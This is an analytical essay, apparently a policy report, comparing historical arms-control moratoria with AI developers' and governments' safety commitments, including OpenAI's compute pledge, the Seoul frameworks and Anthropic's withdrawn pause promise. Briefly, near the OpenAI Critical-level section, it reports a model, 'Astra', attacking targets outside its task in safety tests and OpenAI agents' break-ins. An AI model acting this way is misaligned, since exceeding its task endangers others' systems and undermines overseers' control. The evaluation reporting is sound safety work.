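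The Soviet Union announced on 31 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and began the next day. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev blamed Western threats of war over Germany (Real Time 1960s, *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*). Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, point instead to pressure for testing on both sides. President Kennedy complained that the Soviets had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation" (Real Time 1960s, *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*). For 34 months other countries could see that the Soviet test sites were quiet, but not that people were getting them ready. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the Soviets did, and atmospheric testing the following April.

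On 10 June 1963 Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet Union reciprocated. On 5 August the two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The Belfer Center article credits Kennedy's halt with leading directly to the treaty, and says both sides also cut military budgets, production of material for warheads, and troops in Central Europe. The treaty did not cover underground tests, which were the subject of the dispute over inspection, and France did not sign it.

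Kennedy had made a similar pledge soon after his election, but the Soviet Union had resumed testing anyway. Something other than the wording must explain why the second attempt went better. By June 1963 both sides had finished large series of atmospheric tests. In the same speech, Kennedy also announced that Khrushchev and the British prime minister had already agreed to new talks in Moscow.

### The test moratorium that Washington did not match

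Mikhail Gorbachev announced in July 1985 that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August until the new year, and for longer if the United States also refrained. He extended the moratorium in January 1986 and again in March, this time until the next American test, which came on 10 April. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* recounts that the Soviet state news agency declared the ban over, but that Gorbachev renewed it after the Chernobyl accident. In December he said that Soviet testing would resume after the first American test of 1987, which took place in February.

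The United States carried out more than 20 tests in those 19 months. A secret memorandum to the Soviet leadership in the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1986) gave the number as 23. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported a public statement a few days later that gave the number as 24 and said Washington had not announced four of them. Soviet instruments could evidently detect at least some unannounced tests, but the Reagan administration still gave the difficulty of verification as a reason for not joining.

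The United States had other reasons to keep testing. According to Bidgood and Revill, it was in the middle of a nuclear build-up that had begun in 1981, while Soviet modernisation had slowed. Some officials believed that the Soviets had rushed through extra tests just before the moratorium, and Reagan told reporters that they had "finished their tests". Others suspected that the moratorium was meant to obstruct his planned missile defences. They had some justification, since a Soviet paper for the 1986 Reykjavik summit noted how test limits could hold back American space weapons. Many also remembered that the Soviets had resumed testing in 1961 after an earlier moratorium. In December 1985 Reagan decided that the United States would have to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. If he meant it, better evidence of Soviet sincerity could not have changed his decision.

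The way Gorbachev made the announcement made things worse. He wrote to Reagan only a day before going public, which American officials took as a sign that he expected no agreement. The White House then rushed out its own offer to let Soviet experts measure a test in Nevada, which Moscow dismissed as a distraction.

Gorbachev faced pressure at home for continuing the moratorium. He had to reassure citizens who wrote to him about the risk, and diplomats told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the military was pressing him to end it. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped to revive the subject of nuclear testing, although it never produced the joint halt that Gorbachev had asked for. Experts from the two countries met six times between July 1986 and July 1987, and in 1988 they measured test explosions together. In 1990, two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of tests came into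 force.

### Two promises to give up weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States, whatever other countries did. He confined research to defence, ordered plans to dispose of existing stocks, and backed a British draft treaty. His scientific advisers had concluded that the weapons were slow, unreliable and of little use on a battlefield, and the country had nuclear weapons for deterrence.

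The United States began destroying its biological weapons stocks in July 1971 and later showed a converted facility to the Soviet health minister. The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty covering chemical and biological weapons, but in 1971 it accepted a separate biological one. The two governments published identical drafts that August, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, opened for signature in April 1972.

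The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian network of institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed tainted meat. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. In 1975, signatures alone would have made Nixon's initiative look like a complete success. A Russian scholar cited by Bidgood and Revill says the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. If so, Soviet commanders may have thought they were matching a secret American programme.

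On 27 September 1991 President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove others from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He said he would go ahead whether or not Moscow reciprocated. A failed coup the month before had raised fears about who controlled the Soviet arsenal, so the United States stood to gain a great deal if Moscow put its own weapons into secure storage.

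Gorbachev answered eight days later with a list of cuts that closely followed Bush's and in places went further. Many senior Soviet officials doubted that the American offer was genuine, but the country was in an economic crisis, and one official estimated that the cuts would save about 11 billion roubles. Bush and Yeltsin exchanged another round of pledges in January 1992. Neither country gained the right to inspect the other's withdrawals, and no treaty has covered these weapons.

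Gorbachev's list also included a one-year halt to nuclear tests. This time members of Congress responded with a bill for an American moratorium, which became law in October 1992, and the United States has observed it ever since. The formal test ban of 1996, however, is still not in force. Anews' *UN chief says nuclear tests shatter trust, wants global test ban* (2026) names nine countries that must ratify it first, including the United States, Russia and China.

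### Anti-satellite missiles

The United States promised on 18 April 2022 "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent" anti-satellite missile tests, in which a missile launched from the ground smashes a satellite. A Russian test five months earlier had left more than 1,800 trackable pieces of debris in orbit. Such debris makes a breach easy to notice and threatens everyone's satellites, especially American ones. The promise covers only testing, so the United States may still develop these missiles and even use them in a war (Secure World Foundation, *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, 2025). The wording also permits tests that hit no real satellite (Carnegie Endowment, 2022).

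By January 2025, 37 other countries had made the same promise, though 27 of them are European Union members that committed in a single document, according to European Spaceflight's *EU Member States Commit to Not Test Direct-Ascent ASAT Systems*. Besides the United States, only Russia, China and India have ever carried out such a test, and none of the three has joined. Austria noted when it joined that it had never developed the capability. Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023) counted 37 states in October 2023, including the United States, so only one more seems to have joined in the next 15 months.

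In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the promise, with Russia and China against, according to Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*. India told the UN in October 2026 that voluntary steps can complement a binding treaty but not replace one, according to News India Times' *At UNGA, India reaffirms support for a legally binding treaty to prevent* (2026). A month earlier the US Air Force secretary had said that the United States has weapons in orbit. That gives rivals little reason to infer wider restraint from the 2022 promise, though it does not break it.

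### Biologists and recombinant DNA

In July 1974, Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The group also asked for an international conference to discuss how to proceed.

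About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume, with stricter safeguards for riskier work, but that scientists should not yet attempt the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of this research, issued guidelines that bound the laboratories it funded. As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the pause.

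In *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research*, Fountain (2026) sees the same reluctance to slow down alone among biologists in 1974 as among AI developers today. No one inspected the laboratories, but a biologist who ran one of the experiments covered by the pause could hardly have published the result, and publishing first was most of the reward.

### What the successes have in common

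The cases differ in ways that help to test four common explanations of why rivals follow: the speaker gave up little by taking the step, outsiders could check it, talks were already under way, and few parties had to agree.

| First step | Cost to the speaker | Could outsiders check? | Talks under way? | Parties that mattered | Response and end state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 test suspension | Grew as weapons designers waited | In the air, yes; underground, not fully | Yes | Three, later France | Matched for 34 months, then collapsed |
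| 1963 halt to atmospheric tests | Low, as underground tests continued | Yes | Yes | Three | Treaty in eight weeks |
| 1969 biological weapons | Low | Disposal, partly; secret laboratories, no | Yes | Mainly two | Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke |
| 1974 DNA experiments | Some months of research | Hardly | The letter asked for a conference | Many laboratories | Pause, then guidelines |
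| 1985 test moratorium | Low at first, then higher | Mostly | On missiles, not on a test ban | Two | No match, but joint work on checking |
| 1991 nuclear withdrawals | Low, with savings | Partly | A related treaty was newly signed | Two | Matched in eight days, never codified |
| 2022 anti-satellite tests | Low | Yes | UN talks began a month later | Four | 37 joined, but none of the other three that had tested |

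What rivals would have to give up explains their response better than how little the first mover gives up. The anti-satellite promise required little of the country making it, but the rivals that mattered ignored it. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had finished modernising their arsenals and had weapons they were willing to lose, whereas in 1985 the United States would have had to stop modernising halfway through. Bidgood and Revill suggest that unilateral steps may work better once weapons development has levelled off on both sides.

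Outsiders' ability to check a promise matters more to whether it lasts than to whether rivals match it. American officials could see that Gorbachev had stopped nuclear testing and still refused to join him. The atmospheric test ban covered only tests that other countries could detect, and its main parties kept it, while the biological convention covered work that could be hidden in any laboratory. The 1991 withdrawals show that rivals sometimes reciprocate without inspection, though outsiders then can't tell how completely.

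The explanation that fits the record best is that rivals follow when talks are already under way. Nearly every step that a rival matched came with a negotiation or planned meeting. In 1985, when the rival did not follow, the two governments were discussing missiles, but the White House ruled out a test ban. However, the 1958 suspension ended despite talks, and Russia and China did not take up the anti-satellite promise even though they had a UN forum in which to do so. The number of parties explains least, since the 1985 effort failed with only two parties, while hundreds of laboratories kept to the 1974 pause. Small numbers did help in 1963, when three governments were able to sign a useful treaty without France.

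The table can't properly separate the four yes-or-no explanations, because they can combine in 16 ways and there are only seven cases. It also leaves out trust. Bush and Gorbachev had known each other since 1985, and Bush sent an envoy to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before going on television. Bidgood and Revill admit they can't tell whether the advance notice, the relationship or the size of the cuts did most to persuade him.

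### Remembered successes and foregone conclusions

Historians tend to study first steps that rivals matched. Suppose governments took 40 first steps and rivals matched 6. If historians cover all 6 successes but only 2 of the failures, the success rate will look like 75 percent instead of 15. Bidgood and Revill warn that studying three cases limits how far their findings apply. Nobody seems to have a full list of first steps from which to calculate the true rate.

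Some of the forgotten unilateral steps are recent. In February 2019, after the United States said it would leave the treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles, Russia promised not to deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States showed no interest in discussing the promise until early 2022, and Russia dropped it in August 2025. Dmitry Stefanovich, in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, argues that the promise slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat, but he concedes that Russia may have been unable to build more missiles anyway.

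Governments also like to announce what they were about to do anyway. The anti-satellite promise made explicit what had been implicit American policy since 2008, according to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022). The US Navy was already interested in taking nuclear cruise missiles off its surface ships before Bush ordered it to. Kennedy's halt came with a date for talks. In each case, an earlier change of mind could have led to both the promise and the result, and the promise might have added nothing.

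The best evidence that an announcement itself influenced a rival is what the rival was doing just before it. Gorbachev's reply in 1991 matched Bush's list almost item by item, and his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recorded that sceptical officials had to be persuaded, so Moscow was probably not about to make those cuts that week. The Soviet Union also changed its position on a separate biological weapons treaty after Nixon renounced such weapons, but it did so more than a year later, so other causes, including worsening relations with China, may have contributed.

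### Which cases resemble AI

A frontier developer that proposes a pause would be in much the same position as the Soviet Union when it announced its 1985 moratorium. Companies train and release models at different times, so the one proposing a pause has often just finished a model. Its rivals can then object, as Reagan did to the Soviets, that it is stopping only because it has finished its own work, and they may be right. A developer could weaken that suspicion by announcing the pause before its own next training run and telling its rivals privately well before the public announcement.

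The 1991 withdrawals are a poor guide to whether AI developers would follow a rival's first step. Both governments were getting rid of weapons that had become expensive and worrying, whereas AI developers expect their next models to be worth more than their last. A company can also reverse a pause within a day, much more easily than a government can replace destroyed warheads.

A promise not to release a model is closer to the anti-satellite case, while a promise about training or internal use, which outsiders can't see, is closer to the biological case. In another annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Christopher Park warns that more openness about biology may not increase confidence, because permitted and forbidden research look so alike. An evaluator inside an AI company would face a similar difficulty, since the same computers and staff can improve a model's safety or its capabilities.

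The anti-satellite promise also shows that signatures should be counted only from those able to do what they promise not to do. A promise by a hundred companies not to train a model beyond some limit would change nothing if none of them could afford to train one. Such a promise should be judged by how many of the handful of frontier developers have joined.

Like AI researchers today, the biologists who best understood the danger in 1974 were also competing with each other. But Berg and his colleagues asked other scientists to stop two named kinds of experiment, and the pause was likely to end with a conference within months. The employees' letter of July 2026 asked governments to prepare for a slowdown. Most of the American laboratories also depended on a funder that could make the new rules a condition of its grants. The largest AI companies get their money from investors and customers,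 who have not demanded similar rules.

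## Whether AI developers and governments kept earlier promises

AI developers and governments have been making public promises about safety since 2023, and several are now due. Published documents show whether some of these were kept, but in other cases people still disagree about what was promised.

### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

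*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received close to that amount. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips, including spare capacity between quarterly budgets. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Leike wrote that his group had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute.

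OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. His sources spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their shares. They agreed there was a shortfall but disagreed about when it began. Five said access got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and one said it had been poor from the start.

The wording of the promise makes a breach hard to prove. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, most of the compute would be due in the year to July 2027, and OpenAI could still say it had time. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which is probably a small part of what it has now. The company may well have used that much computing power for safety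 research since then, but it has given outsiders no clear way to tell. Even so, OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, which is hard to reconcile with any reading of the promise.

### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple followed in July 2024. They said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect.

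Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined what all 16 companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. The promise to protect unreleased model weights, for example, became three indicators: a secure environment for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and access only for staff who need it. A company scored 1 if its own published documents showed it had met the indicator, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

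The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores varied even more from one commitment to another than most companies' averages did.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark or trace AI-made audio and images | 92% |
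| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models for dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

The top score overstates how well the companies did, because half of them made no audio or image models and received the marks automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84 percent. The bottom score depends on Palantir, a data-analysis company. The study's charts give it full marks for protecting model weights, but the text gives it none. Without those marks, the average for protecting weights falls to 17 percent, the figure in the abstract, though it is the lowest score either way.

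A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that at least one company met each security indicator, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. Some of the commitments also made little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models.

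The study's scoring is lenient in other respects. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of sexual exploitation. All indicators count equally, so a company gets as much credit for describing what its model can do as for protecting it from theft. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which also helps them sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

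The scores also can't show what the commitments changed. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply, and Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's practices simply fitted the commitments better. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as completion, and that companies report after about six months on what they did.

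### The Seoul deadline

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which opened on 10 February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds in their frameworks.

The deadline is easy to check because companies post their frameworks on their websites. Ten of the 16 companies published a framework, or a draft, by about that date: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before they signed, so they were promising something they had largely done. METR's 2025 list of published frameworks covered 12 companies, two of which had joined the commitments after Seoul. It did not include IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology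 Innovation Institute or Zhipu. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that the count was still 12 in March 2026.

xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which covered future models that it was not yet developing. It said that a revised version would follow within three months, missed that date in May 2025, and published the final framework in August.

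Google met the deadline but then faced a dispute over openness. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and safety tests. A short card followed three weeks later and a fuller report at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them. It had earlier said that the March version was an experimental release and that it would publish documentation when the model was generally available.

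Both sides have a case. The public needed the safety results in March, because hundreds of thousands of people can use an "experimental" model. But the companies had promised in Seoul only to be open about how they applied their frameworks, and had not said how soon after a release they would do so. A fixed deadline for publishing the card, such as the day any member of the public can first use the model, would have prevented the argument.

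### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the strongest of the early promises. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build more capable models outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

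The promise applied whatever rivals did. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote in a footnote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. Anthropic could also amend the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

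Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, described the promise to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (March 2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic had already loosened its terms by then. From October 2024, it allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In March 2025, it also dropped its promise to define each safety level before its models reached the one below.

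Anthropic kept other parts of the policy, apart from small lapses that it reported itself. Its updates page (Anthropic, 2026) lists one round of tests that finished three days late and others that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In May 2025 it applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, including filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards were ready, so it did not need to pause.

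Anthropic's policy required the company to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own once the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher there. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but conceded that it was getting harder to be sure. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which omitted both that threshold and the promise to pause.

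#### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections. It now also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a safety "roadmap" of what it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

Anthropic promises to delay development or release in only two situations, both involving models that could take over or greatly speed up the work of a large research team. If Anthropic has a significant lead in building such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as the lead lasts. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.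 Neither promise applies when nobody has a clear lead and one rival is careless, which is when a race is most likely. In April, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but it already had that freedom and the addition does not commit it to pausing.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is close to the prisoner's dilemma. Firstpost reported that Anthropic told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

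Anthropic's announcement (2026) also gave reasons from experience. The company had hoped that a model reaching a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests could not settle whether a model had reached one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not good evidence that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Meanwhile, the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

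Some of the later safeguards also seemed to be more than any single company could achieve alone. The think tank RAND had concluded that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

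#### Critics and defenders

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke important promises on which other people had relied. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them to the mast. When someone complained online that it was unclear when Anthropic would actually pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, answered by quoting the bold sentence and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes".

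The critics think Anthropic gained a great deal from this impression, because people joined the company, or stopped criticising it, believing that it would stop if it had to. Few of these critics wanted it to keep the promise for its own sake. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking its promise. thezvi agrees, and credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance instead of quietly ignoring the policy later.

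The defenders replied that the promise had always been weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic could revise the policy and, from 2024, had an escape clause. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged the future political environment. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argued that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

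Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they would rather a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it was going to ignore. They also point out that Anthropic did not weaken any existing protection. They still worry that a company that publishes a report calling the risk unacceptable and then releases the model anyway will face much less outcry than one that breaks a promise to pause.

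The defenders have a good argument that withdrawing the promise was better than pretending to keep it. Their argument that Anthropic kept its word is weaker, because being able to revise a policy is not the same as having warned people that the central promise would go when it became hard to keep. Anthropic described the situation that worried it as one that "has not yet arisen", and did not say that a careless rival had already forced it to act. Because it withdrew the promise before the promise had ever required it to pause, rivals can't learn from the episode whether Anthropic would have paused.

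### OpenAI and the Critical level

OpenAI made a similar promise in its Preparedness Framework about models that reach its "Critical" level. In cybersecurity, this roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The April 2025 version requires OpenAI to have strong enough safeguards while developing such a model, and to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

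GPT-6 Astra was the first model to test this promise. On 7 August 2026, a few weeks after disclosing its agents' break-ins, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the then-unreleased model was at the Critical level. According to Reuters, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and began releasing it to selected organisations two days later. The general version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber abilities.

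OpenAI followed through in part. It announced the level publicly, restricted access and accepted some delay. But the framework called for a halt until a Critical standard existed, and OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. That partial pause was consistent with the framework if the new controls amounted to a Critical standard. OpenAI made that judgement itself, and only 27 days passed between its first warning and the release.

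Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The model attacked targets outside its task in 29 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web. This was not a breach, because OpenAI had promised to make such a model safe with its safeguards on, but keeping that promise depends heavily on whether the safeguards work. OpenAI's wider pause later in September followed a different incident.

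### What governments promised

Before the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After it won, the King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", without naming a bill or giving a date. Ministers then delayed the legislation several times. The government's update on AI of 7 September 2026 still listed no bill on frontier AI, and a week later a parliamentary committee on human rights called for a comprehensive one. The government can argue that it has missed no formal deadline because its term has not ended.

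Labour promised in the same sentence of its manifesto to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, and Parliament banned it in 2025. That promise covered a specific act, had wide support and did not threaten any company that Britain hoped to attract.

Governments have also made promises to one another at a series of AI summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of AI risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies". The scientific work went well, with an international panel of experts publishing an interim report in May 2024 and a full one in January 2025. Governments also agreed in Seoul to link their AI safety institutes, which met in November 2024. The promise about policies was so loose that almost any country could claim to have kept it.

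Companies at Bletchley also agreed that governments should be able to test new models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind had given Britain's institute some early access but that several other leading developers had not. Anthropic and OpenAI later let the British and American institutes test some of their models before release.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU made a more demanding commitment in Seoul. They agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risk and hoped to have proposals to discuss by the Paris summit in February 2025. Governments adopted no such thresholds in Paris, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's general declaration.

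### Which features went with follow-through

| Promise | When due | Could outsiders check? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of its 2023 compute | Over four years, to July 2027 | No | Far short after ten months, according to Kahn's sources; team disbanded |
| 16 companies: White House commitments | No date | Only through what companies publish | Evidence for about half of the indicators by the end of 2024 |
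| 16 companies: publish a framework | February 2025 | Yes | Ten did so, one of them with only a draft |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards | When a model might need them | Partly | Applied in May 2025 |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | When safeguards fell behind | Partly | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
| OpenAI: halt at the Critical level | When a model reached it | Partly | Partial pause, then a restricted release |
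| Britain: law on frontier AI | No date | Yes | No bill by September 2026 |
| Governments: shared risk thresholds | Hoped for by February 2025 | Yes | None adopted |
| Governments: scientific report | Before the next summits | Yes | Published |

There are five questions to ask of a promise: what specific act it requires, what date or trigger applies, whether outsiders can check it, what happens if it is broken, and who can revoke it. The first three help explain the results in the table. Promises to publish a particular document by a particular time, such as the Seoul frameworks and the scientific report, have the best record. OpenAI's compute promise met none of these three conditions, since nobody knew how to calculate the share, how much was due each year, or how much the team received.

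Promises that were easy to check were not always kept. Britain has no AI law, and governments did not agree on thresholds in Paris. Keeping these promises required agreement from others, in Parliament or in foreign governments, whereas a company can write a framework on its own.

We can learn much less from the record about the other two questions, because the answers hardly vary. None of the nine promises carried a fixed penalty for breaking it, so they can't show how well a penalty would work. Every speaker could also revise or reinterpret its own promise. OpenAI lost Leike and some of its reputation over its compute promise, and Anthropic lost the trust of people such as Habryka, but neither company changed course as a result.

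How hard a promise was to keep explains the outcomes at least as well as its wording does. A framework takes a few people some months to write. Anthropic says it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, and it gave up the promise to pause when it expected the next levels to be far more expensive. Companies also tend to promise things they already do or would like to do. A company that makes nine easy promises and one hard one can break the hard one and still have kept 90 percent. A rival trying to predict how the company would behave in a race should therefore look only at whether it kept the hard one.

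## Whether one AI developer's promise leads others to match it

One of Anthropic's main reasons for making promises on its own is that it expects rivals to copy them. Amodei calls this the "race to the top". In his November essay, he describes it as showing by example that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to bring the rest of the industry along. If he is right, a unilateral promise can have more effect than the payoff table implies, because it reduces what rivals gain by racing.

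### Recruits, customers and the media

Amodei describes recruitment in the most detail. He says many of Anthropic's hires joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. When candidates accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody directs it.

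In the payoff table for the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets 5 from racing alone and 4 from joint restraint. Suppose a developer that races while its rival holds back loses researchers to that rival, and this lowers its payoff by more than 1. It would then do better to match its rival's restraint, and the game becomes an assurance game. But if both developers race, researchers who dislike racing have no more careful employer to join, so each developer still gets 2 and joint racing remains stable. Recruitment can therefore give a developer a reason to match its rival's restraint, but each still needs confidence that the other will keep it up.

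The evidence for the recruitment effect is mostly Amodei's own account, in which he doesn't name the practices or the companies that adopted them. thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how much recruits care. Candidates also can only reward practices they can see, so a published policy or a well-known evaluator may attract them, while a company that quietly spends more on guarding its model weights will get little credit.

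Anthropic's strategy of staying in the lead gives it more influence over its rivals, but Amodei acknowledges that it also speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that rivals then copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices, and that those practices are still far from adequate. He also points to Amodei's admission that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the case for staying there.

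### The spread of safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are the best-known practice that began at one company and spread. According to *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, other leading companies "followed suit" after Anthropic published the first. The dates are consistent with that account, but also with other explanations.

| Date | Who published a first framework | What governments were doing |
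|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Preparing for the Bletchley Park summit in November |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Following up on that summit |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | About to meet in Seoul |
| By February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI | Holding companies to the deadline set in Seoul |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic within eight months, before they had signed anything that required it. They compete with Anthropic for many of the same researchers, so their timing is the best evidence for Amodei's claim. But Meta and xAI also compete for those researchers, and they published only as the Seoul deadline arrived. For the seven later companies, their promise to governments to publish by a set date explains the timing better than competition for researchers does.

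The early followers may also have been responding to influences other than Anthropic. Before Bletchley, the British government had asked leading developers to describe their safety policies. ARC Evals, the group that became METR, published its own case for such policies in the same month as Anthropic's. If the developers were all hearing the same advice and preparing for the same summit, OpenAI might have written a framework without Anthropic's example. Anthropic still made the task easier by producing a text that others could adapt, and governments would have struggled to ask 16 companies for a kind of document that nobody had written.

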